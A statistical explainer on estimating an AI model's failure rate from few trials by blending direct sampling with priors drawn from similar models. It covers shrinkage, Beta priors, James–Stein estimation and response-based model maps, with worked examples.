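# Estimating an AI model's failure rate by combining evidence from similar models with direct sampling

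## The problem of measuring a failure rate with few trials

The failure rate of an AI model is the probability that it fails a trial drawn at random from a stated test distribution. Before releasing, buying or approving a model, evaluators estimate this rate to learn how often the model will give a wrong medical answer, leave a software bug unfixed or comply with a harmful request. The simplest method is to run the model on a random sample of trials and report the share it fails. This works well with thousands of trials, but with only twenty, the share can differ greatly from the true failure rate by chance. For many current tests, an evaluator can pay for only about twenty trials.

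Similar models that have already been tested often provide a second source of information. A prediction from these reference models isn't affected by chance variation in twenty trials of the target model, the one under test, but it may be wrong for that model. Survey statisticians have long averaged direct estimates with predictions like these. According to Kawano, Li and Parker's *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), the standard method dates from 1979 and was used for groups with few respondents in a large survey. Researchers have applied it to AI evaluation since 2024. The average is called a blended estimate, and the mixing weight is the share of it that comes from the target model's own trials.

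### What the rate depends on

A failure rate of 5% means nothing until the evaluator has specified the model, its settings, the distribution of test inputs, and what counts as a failure.

Evaluators can easily overlook that a model's failure rate depends on its settings. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave a model a fixed set of safety prompts 100 times each and found a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Each figure is right for its own setting, so an evaluator who lowers the temperature to get steadier answers measures a different failure rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with true-or-false questions on which the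 model's chance of a right answer ranges evenly from one third to one. On average it fails a third of the time. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets a question right whenever its chance was above one half, and the failure rate drops to a quarter. Reasoning effort can also matter a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum on the composite index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently.

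The definition of failure needs the same care. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, a code change that fails any blocking check scores zero, even if the rest of it is sound. A more lenient rule would give a lower failure rate for the same code.

Most published results report accuracy, the share of answers that a model gets right. On a pass/fail test the failure rate is one minus the accuracy, so findings about the absolute error of accuracy estimates also apply to failure rates. The relative error can be much larger for the failure rate. If a model's accuracy is 95%, an estimate of 94% overstates the failure rate by a fifth (6% instead of 5%). Graded scores can't be converted to failure rates by subtraction. Translation tests often use BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far a translation overlaps with a human one, and an average BLEU of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the translations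 failed. To get a failure rate from such scores, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off and count the individual translations that score below it.

In its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of one benchmark (a standard set of test items) from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate because even the entire benchmark is only a sample of that wider set. Two models may therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to show a difference on the wider set.

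### The direct estimate

Suppose the target model has failure rate p and the evaluator runs it on m independent trials; m is the query budget. Score each trial 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. One such score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The direct estimate is the average of the m scores, which is the share of failures, and averaging independent scores divides the variance by their number:

variance of the direct estimate = p(1 − p) / m

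The square root of this variance is the standard error, a measure of the typical miss.

If a model's true failure rate is 5% and an evaluator runs 20 trials, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 20), or about 4.9 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the rate itself. The chance that all 20 trials pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the evaluator then reports a failure rate of zero. There is about a 38% chance of one failure, which gives the correct estimate of 5%, and about a 19% chance of two, which gives an estimate of 10%. In the remaining cases, about one in thirteen, the estimate is 15% or more.

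The evaluator does not know p and has to use the observed failure rate in the formula instead. If all twenty trials pass, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that the usual error bars, which assume that the average of many scores follows a bell curve, are mostly far too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, and at a true failure rate of 5%, reducing it to one percentage point takes 475. A model that fails on average once in a thousand trials would more likely than not show no failures in 475 trials, so rates that low call for other methods.

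The formula also assumes independent trials. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Repeating a question also adds less information than asking a new one. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer ranges evenly from 0 to 1, one third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from randomness in the answers. Repeats reduce only the second part, so asking four questions five times each gives an estimate with more than twice the variance of one from twenty different questions. Repeats make more sense when the goal is to measure the failure rate on one particular prompt, as it was for Broadwater, who warns that three samples or fewer per prompt can miss intermittent failures.

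Non-random sampling is a more serious problem, because running more trials does not fix it. Kawano and colleagues took PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated every reply, and sampled it so that rejected replies appeared about twice as often as the others. The error in estimated satisfaction persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time.

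### Drawing from a fixed benchmark

If the evaluator only wants the failure rate on a benchmark of M fixed questions, and draws m of them without replacement, every question drawn leaves fewer unknown. The variance shrinks by a factor that survey statisticians call the finite-population correction:

variance = p(1 − p) / m × (M − m) / (M − 1)

Here p is the share of the M questions that the model fails. With 1,000 questions and 20 trials, the factor is 0.98 and hardly matters, but it matters a good deal on a small benchmark. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a physics test with 40 questions. If a model fails two of them, p is 5%, and a random half of the test estimates it with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 without the factor. The chance that this half misses both failures is 24%. When m equals M, the factor is zero and the direct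 estimate is exact.

This holds only if the model gives one settled answer to each question. If its answers vary from run to run, the correction applies only to the variance from the choice of questions, and asking every question once still leaves the variance from the answers. The correction also does not apply when the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the benchmark.

### A steady guide that may be wrong

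Bias is the gap between the truth and the average value that an estimate would take if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times. Variance measures the spread around that average. Under random sampling the direct estimate has no bias: over many sets of twenty trials the zeros, fives and tens average out at 5%. All of its error is variance. Mean squared error (MSE), the expected squared distance between estimate and truth, takes in both:

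MSE = bias² + variance

In the example, the direct estimate has an MSE of 0.0024. Suppose that several models with similar training, each tested on thousands of questions, failed 8% of the time on average, and that the evaluator predicts 8% for the target model. This is a crude similarity prior; finer ones give more weight to the models whose responses most resemble the target's. The prediction doesn't depend on which twenty questions are drawn, so it has practically no variance. Its bias is three percentage points, which gives an MSE of 0.0009. With twenty trials, this biased prediction is therefore more accurate than the unbiased direct estimate, but the direct estimate becomes more accurate at 53 trials.

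The comparison reverses with more trials because the direct estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as the number of trials grows, while the prediction stays at 8%. Adding more reference models gives a more precise average for those models, but the target may still differ from that average because it had other training data or is more capable. The evaluator cannot know the prediction's exact bias without knowing p. A weighted average of the two estimates can have a lower MSE than either, and the best weight depends on how the prediction's squared bias compares with the direct estimate's variance.

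Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, tested two ways of estimating a model's score on tasks from HELM-Lite, a public suite of language-model tests, using results from up to 95 models. They held out one family of related models at a time and estimated each member's score, first from the average score of the other models and then from the member's own score on a small random set of questions. The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate, in percentage points, for the three pass/fail tasks. The fourth task was translation, which they scored by BLEU.

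| Task | Average of reference models | Direct estimate, 1 question | 4 questions | 16 questions | 64 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 9.3 | 46.2 | 19.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 13.1 | 42.9 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 23.4 | 35.3 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 |

The reference average, taken over all the other models, has the same error however many questions the evaluator asks, while the error of the direct estimate roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples. The number of questions needed for the direct estimate to become more accurate depends on how much the models differ from one another. They differ widely in mathematics, where a direct estimate from four questions is already more accurate than the reference average. In legal reasoning, the reference average is still as accurate as a direct estimate from 16 questions.

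### Costly trials and cached results

The problem has grown because trials have become expensive. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that its ten top-scoring models cost between $0.96 and $13.04 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $10.04. At that price, testing one model at one setting costs about $200 for twenty trials and almost $4,800 for the 475 trials needed to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

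Much of the expense comes from testing agents, which work through a task over many steps and call a model at least once per step. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 figures of $715 to $935 for one pass of a frontier model over the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, and up to $2,270 for a related test that includes images. A team tuning an agent may repeat such a pass dozens of times. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would have cost roughly $320,000. Using only a small subset of informative tasks cut the cost of older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while nearly preserving the ranking of models, but it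 cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Human graders add to the cost when no program can check the answer.

The newer benchmarks are also small. Six of the nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis index have 132 questions or fewer, so even an evaluator who pays to run every question gets a noisy estimate of performance on the wider set of similar tasks.

Meanwhile, the number of models to test keeps rising. Developers fine-tune a model on new data, merge two models, train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or rewrite the system prompt, and each variant has its own failure rate. Helm and colleagues argue that most practitioners are testing variants like these, or checking that a modification has done no harm, rather than working at the frontier. Close relatives of these models have often already been tested on the same benchmark, and their responses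 saved.

The availability of this old material varies. Shi and colleagues gathered more than 21,000 recorded agent runs with known outcomes on three benchmarks, and describe such records as readily available. Hugging Face, however, says that teams mostly publish a single accuracy number and rarely share the answers behind it, so the next group pays to repeat the same runs. An evaluator can compute a crude average of reference models from accuracy numbers alone, but needs the answers themselves to compare models response by response. This favours developers and testing organisations that have kept their own archives.

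## The arithmetic of blending a biased and a noisy estimate

If D is the direct estimate, S the similarity prior and w the mixing weight, then

blend = wD + (1 − w)S

Forecasters have used averages of this form since Bates and Granger (1969), according to *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022). The best w depends on how large the errors of D and S are and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

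### The best weight

The error of the blend is w(D − p) + (1 − w)(S − p), where p is the true failure rate. Squaring this and taking the expected value gives

MSE of the blend = w²v + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)c

Here v is the variance of the direct estimate, B is the MSE of the prior (its squared bias plus its variance), and c is the expected product of the two errors. Since D is unbiased, c is the covariance of D and S. It is zero if the prior comes from data unrelated to the target model's trials, even if the prior is biased.

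With c = 0, the MSE is w²v + (1 − w)²B. Its slope with respect to w is 2wv − 2(1 − w)B, which is zero at

w* = B / (B + v)

At this weight the MSE reaches its minimum:

minimum MSE = Bv / (B + v)

The less accurate the prior, the more weight the direct estimate gets, and vice versa. The minimum is always smaller than both B and v, since it equals either one multiplied by a fraction below 1.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10%, a prior built from related models predicts 6% with no variance, and the evaluator can run 25 trials. Then B is 0.04², or 0.0016, and v is 0.1 × 0.9 / 25, or 0.0036. The best weight on the direct estimate is 0.0016 / 0.0052, about 0.31, and the minimum MSE is about 0.0011. The root MSE is 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6 for the direct estimate and 4 for the prior. If three of the 25 trials fail, the direct estimate is 12% and the blend is 7.85%.

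The blend is biased. Over many sets of 25 trials it averages 7.2%, which is 2.8 points too low. It still has a lower MSE than the direct estimate because its variance is less than a tenth as large.

*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) studies the same problem for companies that run thousands of randomized tests of product changes and want to use old tests to improve the estimate from a new one. It proves that, at the best weight, the blend has a lower MSE than the direct estimate for any finite bias. The reduction is v² / (B + v), which shrinks as the bias grows. If the prior in the example were 50% instead of 6%, the best weight on the direct estimate would be 0.98, and the root MSE would fall only from 6 points to 5.93.

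Their proof assumes that the evaluator knows B. In practice the evaluator has to estimate w, for instance by cross-validation on the reference models.

Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the case of several priors, whose biases can cancel. If one group of reference models predicts 6% and another predicts 13%, weights of 3/7 and 4/7 give the true rate of 10%. But the evaluator doesn't know which prediction is too low and which is too high, and has to infer this from the same noisy trials. Zhang and colleagues found that weights fitted to estimated biases partly fit the noise, and that restricting how far the weights can differ between sources limits the resulting error.

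### How wrong the weight can be

Moderate mistakes in w add little error. The MSE exceeds its minimum by (w − w*)²(B + v), which grows slowly near the optimum. With 25 trials, weighting both estimates equally gives a root MSE of 3.6 points, compared with 3.3 at the optimal weight.

A larger mistake can make the blend worse than the direct estimate alone. The blend is more accurate as long as w²v + (1 − w)²B is less than v. Moving w²v to the other side gives (1 − w)²B < (1 − w²)v. Since 1 − w² is (1 − w)(1 + w), dividing both sides by 1 − w leaves

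(1 − w)B < (1 + w)v

With 25 trials, B is smaller than v, so the blend improves on the direct estimate for every weight w from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With 400 trials, v drops to 0.000225, which gives the direct estimate a standard error of 1.5 points. The blend then improves on the direct estimate only if w is above 0.75. The best weight is 0.88, with a root MSE of 1.4 points. Equal weights give 2.1 points, which is worse than using the direct estimate alone.

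For a given w, the condition also sets a limit on the prior's error, below which the blend is better than the direct estimate. The limit is about 1.7 standard errors of the direct estimate at w = 0.5 and 4.4 at w = 0.9. But a larger w also reduces the possible gain. At w = 0.9, even a perfect prior lowers the root MSE by only 10%. Oberst and colleagues call the limit on the prior's error the bias threshold, and recommend looking at a method's error across the range of possible biases before using it.

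They also point out that when there is only one quantity to estimate, no way of combining the two estimates can beat the direct estimate at every possible bias. The evaluator can estimate the prior's bias by subtracting the direct estimate from it, but the difference contains all the noise of the direct estimate. In the example with 25 trials, the true bias is −4 points and its estimate has a standard error of 6 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a prior that is four points too low from one that is exactly right. Better information about the bias has to come from outside the target's trials, mainly from how well the same kind of prediction worked for models whose failure rates are already known.

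### When the same trials feed both estimates

Some similarity priors use the target model's own responses. Helm and colleagues run the target model on m questions, compare its answers with the reference models' answers to the same questions, and predict its score from where it falls among those models. The same m answers also supply the direct estimate. If the target by chance fails an unusually large number of the questions, the direct estimate of its failure rate rises. Its answers may also look more like those of weaker models, which raises the predicted failure rate. The two errors therefore tend to have the same sign, and c is positive.

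Setting the slope of the full MSE formula to zero gives the best weight for this case:

w* = (B − c) / (B + v − 2c)

and the minimum MSE becomes (Bv − c²) / (B + v − 2c).

For example, a prior could have the same MSE as before, 0.0016, made up of a squared bias of 0.0012 and a variance of 0.0004, which gives a standard deviation of 2 points. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the direct estimate from 25 trials, whose standard deviation is 6 points, then c is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.06, or 0.0006. The best weight on the direct estimate falls from 0.31 to 0.25, and the lowest possible root MSE rises from 3.3 points to 3.7. An evaluator who ignores c and keeps the weight at 0.31 still gets a root MSE of about 3.7. In this case, almost all of the increase in error comes from the two estimates partly repeating the same information, and very little comes from using the wrong weight.

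Overlap can also make blending useless. If c equals B, the formula gives w* = 0, so the direct estimate gets no weight. This happens when an evaluator blends the direct estimate with one that already combines a prior and the same trials at the best weight. In the 25-trial example, the optimal blend has an MSE of 0.0011 and its covariance with the direct estimate is also 0.0011, so any further weight on the direct estimate would count the trials twice.

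The evaluator can make c zero by using one set of trials to find similar models and another for the direct estimate. Each estimate then uses fewer trials, which is a drawback when there are only 25.

### Why the weight must rise with the number of trials

Unlike the direct estimate, a blend with a fixed weight below 1 is not consistent. As the number of trials grows, it converges on wp + (1 − w)S, which differs from the true failure rate by (1 − w) times the prior's error. If the evaluator keeps the weight at 0.31 because that was best for 25 trials, the estimate in the example settles at 7.2%.

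The table shows the root MSE of each method in percentage points. The prior alone has a root MSE of 4 points throughout.

| Trials | Direct estimate | Best weight w* | Blend at the best weight | Blend with w fixed at its 25-trial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.00 | 0.31 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.64 | 2.40 | 2.92 |
| 400 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 2.81 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 2.78 |

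The fixed-weight blend becomes worse than the direct estimate after 106 trials. At the best weight, the blend is slightly better at any number of trials, but the advantage is negligible by 1,600 trials.

For the blend to be consistent, the prior's weight must shrink towards zero as m grows. The best weight for the prior is v / (B + v), which falls roughly in proportion to 1/m once m is large, because v is p(1 − p)/m. Helm and colleagues use a simpler rule that sets the direct estimate's weight, w, to m/M, the fraction of the benchmark's M questions that the target has answered. The prior's weight therefore reaches zero, and the blend becomes exact, when the target has answered every question. However, the rule ignores the prior's accuracy. On the 437 questions of MATH, a sample of 64 gives the direct estimate a weight of only about 0.15. The blend's average absolute error there was 6.1 points,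 against 3.9 for the direct estimate alone.

### The prior as a number of earlier trials

Bayesian statistics arrives at the same kind of weighted average and changes the weight automatically. The evaluator describes what is plausible before the trials by a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its height at a failure rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, and its mean is a/(a + b). The probability of seeing k failures in m trials is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + m − k. Its mean is the new estimate:

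estimate = (a + k) / (a + b + m)

The evaluator would get the same number by pretending to have run a + b earlier trials, of which a failed, and pooling them with the real ones. The formula is also a blend of k/m, the direct estimate, and a/(a + b), the prior mean, with mixing weight

w = m / (m + a + b)

As m grows, w approaches 1, and the estimate is consistent for any fixed a and b.

This weight matches w* when a + b equals p(1 − p)/B. In the running example that is 0.09 / 0.0016, or 56.25, which is the number of trials at which the direct estimate would be as accurate as the prior. With a mean of 6%, a is 3.375 and b is 52.875. Three failures in 25 trials then give 6.375 / 81.25, or 7.85%, the same blend as before. After 400 trials the weight is 400 / 456.25, or 0.88, also as before. If none of the 25 trials fails, the blended estimate is 4.2%, while the direct estimate is zero.

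Expressing a prior's weight as a number of trials makes it easier to see what happens when an evaluator trusts the prior too much. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help* (2026) studies priors obtained by asking language models, and gives a formula for the largest sample size at which a biased prior reduces error in regression. The same algebra applies to the running example. If the evaluator counts the prior as at most 112 trials, twice the right number, the blend has a lower MSE than the direct estimate for any number of real trials. If the evaluator counts it as 900 trials, which is equivalent to expecting an error of one point when the actual error is four, the blend is better only up to 64 real trials. At 400 real trials, its root MSE is 2.8 points, nearly double that of the direct estimate.

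In the derivation above, B was the squared error of the prior for one particular model. In the Bayesian version, a Beta distribution describes a population of models whose failure rates scatter around the prior mean, and B is the average squared distance from that mean. A weight that is right on average for this population can still be wrong for the model being evaluated.

### Learning the prior from many cases

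The evaluator still has to find a and b. Some methods estimate the prior mean from data but choose the prior's strength, a + b, by hand. *DIAG* (2026), a method for producing training data in mathematics, estimates for each topic the share of sampled questions that yield a usable training example. It sets the prior mean to the overall share across topics and fixes a + b at a small constant. Empirical Bayes methods estimate both the mean and the strength from the data.

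Observed failure rates vary across models partly because the true rates differ and partly by chance. The evaluator can estimate the variance due to chance from the failure rates and the number of trials, then subtract it to estimate the variance of the true rates. Suppose that 30 reference models, tested on 100 trials each, have an average failure rate of 6%, and that their observed rates have a variance of 0.00215. Averaging p(1 − p)/100 over the models, where p is a model's failure rate, gives a variance due to chance of about 0.00055. Subtracting this leaves 0.0016 as the estimated variance of the true rates, which corresponds to a standard deviation of four percentage points.

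A Beta distribution with a mean of 6% and a variance of 0.0016 has a + b of about 34. For a new model with 25 trials, this prior gives the direct estimate a weight of 0.42. This is higher than the ideal 0.31 because chance variation is smaller at a failure rate of 6% than at the target's true 10%, which the evaluator doesn't know. If the target's rate is 10%, the root MSE is 3.4 points, compared with 3.3 at the ideal weight.

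Researchers training language models face a similar problem, since they often estimate a model's success rate on each prompt from a handful of attempts. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a Beta prior shared across prompts and re-estimated at each training step. This gave a lower MSE than using each prompt's observed success rate alone. The paper's main method, which also uses discounted results from earlier attempts, lowered the error further.

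Machine-learning researchers used this idea to compare models before large language models existed. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, estimated the difference in accuracy between two classifiers on each of several data sets. Their model estimates the distribution of these differences and pulls the separate estimates towards each other. They proved that this lowers the MSE even though the repeated measurements on each data set are correlated because their training sets overlap.

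Learning a prior from similar models requires enough of them. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which applies empirical Bayes to randomized experiments with several treatments, warns that the estimated spread of the true values is noisy when there are few treatments. An evaluator with four reference models can easily conclude that their failure rates hardly differ, and then give the prior far too much weight.

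### The James–Stein result

Empirical Bayes seems to depend on the assumption that the cases come from a common population. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that a version of it reduces total error without that assumption. Their setting has N separate quantities, each with one independent, unbiased measurement whose errors follow a bell curve with the same known variance σ². Let x be the measurement for one case, x̄ the average over all cases, and T the sum of the squared distances of the measurements from x̄. The estimate for each case, in the form that shrinks towards the average, is

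estimate = x̄ + (1 − (N − 3)σ² / T)(x − x̄)

The factor in front of (x − x̄) is the mixing weight w, estimated from the data. When the measurements lie far apart compared with their noise, T is large and the estimates stay close to the measurements. When noise could explain most of the spread, the estimates move most of the way to the average.

James and Stein's theorem shows that the shrunken estimates have a lower expected squared error, summed over all cases, than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. This requires at least three cases if the statistician picks the point to shrink towards in advance, and at least four if that point is the average of the measurements. As Oberst and colleagues noted, there is no such guarantee for a single case. Even when the expected total falls, the estimate for an unusual case can get worse. An evaluator who measures 20 models and wants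 the whole set of failure rates to be as accurate as possible can use the result directly, but the guarantee doesn't cover an evaluator who cares about a single new model.

Estimating the weight from the data adds little error compared with knowing the best weight. The textbook chapter *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* gives an example with 20 cases whose true values have the same variance as the noise, σ². In units of σ², the expected total squared error is 20 for the raw measurements, 11.5 for the James–Stein estimate, which estimates the weight from the data, and 10 for an estimate made knowing the distribution of true values.

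Pass/fail results don't quite meet the theorem's assumptions, because the noise in a failure rate depends on the rate itself. According to *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026), which cites a 1971 result by Johnson, no shrinkage method improves on the direct estimates for every possible set of pass/fail rates. For example, if some models never fail and the others always do, every direct estimate is exactly right, and shrinkage can only add error. Shrinkage can still reduce error substantially when the rates are less extreme.

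### Batting averages

The best-known demonstration uses baseball batting averages, the share of attempts that produce a hit. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and used those results to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. They transformed the averages so that chance variation was about the same for every player, applied the James–Stein formula, and converted the results back. The table shows five of the players.

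| Player | First 45 attempts | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' early averages and 5.01 for the James–Stein estimates, a ratio of 3.5. The James–Stein estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players, but not for Clemente or Rodriguez. The gain does not depend on the transformation. When the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* applies the formula to the plain averages, the total squared error falls to 28% of its original value.

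The formula gave each player's own record a weight of only 0.21, so the group average counted for about 170 attempts against the player's 45. This was reasonable because professional players differ much less in ability than their averages over 45 attempts suggest. Those early averages ranged from .156 to .400, but averages for the rest of the season ranged only from .200 to .346.

The example uses a single set of 18 players, and Efron and Morris call it contrived. But they did not pick it after trying several, and they deliberately included Clemente, a known exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be less favourable to the method. The rest-of-season averages that served as the truth are also noisy, since some players had as few as 70 further attempts. Efron and Morris point out that allowing for this noise would make the method look even better, because it adds the same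 amount to both error totals.

All 18 players had the same number of attempts, so they could share one weight. Reference models often have different numbers of trials. Efron and Morris dealt with this in a second example, on rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They expressed each city's rate as a proportion above or below what its age distribution would predict. Each city's weight was again B / (B + v), but with its own v. The city with the highest measured excess, 0.293, had a standard error of 0.304, and its estimate dropped to 0.035. The next city had a measured excess of 0.214 but a standard error of only 0.039, and its estimate fell only to 0.192. The Fay–Herriot model, the 1979 survey method, uses the same weights but shrinks each group towards its own prediction instead of a common average.

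## Predicting a model's results from models that respond alike

An average over all reference models gives every target the same prediction, so an evaluator can do better by finding which reference models the target resembles. Two models that choose the same answers to twenty questions will probably fail similar shares of the remaining questions. The Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS), the method Helm and colleagues tested on HELM-Lite, builds a similarity prior from such resemblances. It needs only the models' answers, so it also works for models whose weights and training data are secret.

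### From answers to a map of models

The evaluator runs the target on m questions and looks up the reference models' saved answers to the same questions. An embedding function turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers. For multiple-choice questions, Helm and colleagues use a vector with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other. For free text, they use a sentence-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. If a model has answered the same question several times, the method averages the vectors of those answers.

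The method computes the distance between two models by squaring the differences between their vectors, adding the squares over all m questions and taking the square root. On a multiple-choice test with one answer per question, each agreement adds 0 to the sum and each disagreement adds 2. Suppose three reference models, A, B and C, and a target, T, have answered the same 20 questions.

| Pair | Disagreements | Squared distance | Distance |
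|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| A and C | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B and C | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| T and A | 10 | 20 | 4.5 |
| T and B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| T and C | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The next step, multidimensional scaling, gives each model a position on a map so that distances on the map match those in the table as closely as possible. The classical version starts from the matrix of squared distances. It subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, adds the mean of the whole matrix, and multiplies the result by −1/2. In the example, every row has a mean of 10, counting the zero for a model's distance to itself, so a squared distance s becomes 5 − s/2. The eigenvectors of the new matrix give the map's axes, and each eigenvalue measures how far the models spread along its axis. Here the eigenvalues are 16, 4, 0 and 0, so two axes reproduce all the distances exactly. The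 models are at the corners of a rectangle, with A at (−2, −1), B at (2, −1), C at (−2, 1) and T at (2, 1).

Only the last step uses scores. It relates the reference models' positions to their known results on the full benchmark. Suppose A fails 10% of it, B 30% and C 14%. Nearest-neighbour prediction gives T the same failure rate as B, 30%. Linear regression finds that the failure rate rises by 5 points per unit along the first axis and by 2 points per unit along the second, so it predicts 34% for T. Helm and colleagues prefer linear regression because it was more accurate on every task. With four medical-exam questions, for example, its average error was 9.4 points, compared with 12.0 for the single nearest neighbour. A Gaussian process could replace it and would also estimate how uncertain each prediction is.

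The evaluator must choose how many axes to keep. Keeping only the first in the example would put T in the same place as B, and A in the same place as C, although the models in each pair disagreed on two questions. Helm and colleagues tried 1 to 32 axes with up to 95 models and found that four to eight worked well on all four tasks. With 32 axes, the regression overfitted to the particular reference models. The choice of embedding function also matters when there are few questions. On one mathematics subtask, the best of six sentence-embedding models gave an error about 20% lower than the worst with a single question, but all six performed about equally with 30.

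Some sets of questions also separate the models better than others. Helm and colleagues propose drawing many candidate sets at random, building a map of the reference models from each, and keeping the set whose map best explains the reference models' known scores. This takes no new trials, and it lowered the error on a mathematics subtask with eight questions, but the benefit shrank as the number of questions grew. The chosen set is also not a random sample, so an evaluator who plans to combine the prediction with a direct estimate from the same questions should expect that the direct estimate may be biased.

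Using too few reference models can increase prediction error more than choosing questions poorly. When Helm and colleagues used only 20 randomly chosen reference models, half of the errors on MATH were between 7.8 and 20.1 points, and the largest were above 40.

Because the map does not depend on marks, an evaluator can predict a failure rate without marking the target's answers. This is useful when marking requires human experts or expensive simulations. But without marks, the evaluator has no direct estimate to combine with the prediction and no way to correct its bias.

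### What the theorem guarantees

Helm and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that nearest-neighbour prediction has a lower MSE than the direct estimate from the same questions, given enough reference models.

One is that benchmark scores vary smoothly over the map. Formally, there is a number γ such that the scores of any two models differ by at most γ times the distance between their true positions, which are the positions the method would find if it had the full distribution of each model's answers. T and B are 2 units apart, so if γ is 6 points per unit, their failure rates can differ by at most 12 points.

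The other assumption is that every target has near neighbours. A model drawn at random from the population must have some chance of falling within any given distance of the target, however small, so an evaluator who draws enough models will eventually find one that close.

The prediction error is then at most

γ × (δ + 2c)

where δ is the distance on the map between the target and its nearest neighbour, and c is the largest error in any model's position. The position error counts twice because both the target and the neighbour may be misplaced. More reference models reduce δ and more answers per question reduce c, so enough of both will push the bound below any chosen level. The MSE of the direct estimate from m questions does not change in the meantime. At some number of reference models, the prediction therefore becomes more accurate.

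Errors in the models' positions on the map arise because a model's answers vary from run to run. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2025) proved a bound on these errors in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*. The bound's main term is proportional to n/√(mr), where n is the number of models, m the number of questions and r the number of answers each model gives per question. For the error to vanish as n grows, they require r to grow faster than n². The version that Helm and colleagues use requires r to grow faster than n³, so doubling the number of models calls for more than eight times as many answers from every model to every question. If each model always gives the same answer to a question at temperature 0, one run is enough and the requirement no longer applies. The bound of Acharyya and colleagues also grows as the map's smallest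 eigenvalue shrinks, so noise distorts the map most when the map includes axes along which the models hardly differ.

The theorem does not give the number of reference models needed. That number depends on γ and on how many models lie near the target, and the evaluator knows neither in advance. It can be very large, because neighbours become scarce as the number of axes grows. If models are spread evenly over the map, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes four times as many models with two axes and 256 times as many with eight.

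The smoothness assumption is also demanding because it implies that two models in the same position have exactly the same failure rate on the full benchmark. If the evaluator asks one question with four options, and each model's answer never varies, the map has only four possible positions, and models with very different failure rates will share them. Adding reference models cannot remove that error; the evaluator has to ask more questions. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only in a probabilistic sense when part of the benchmark is used, and their experiments show a remaining error. With all available reference models, the direct estimate became more accurate than the DKPS prediction at about 10 questions on one mathematics subtask, and somewhere beyond 30 on the other three subtasks they plotted.

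### Models that answered different questions

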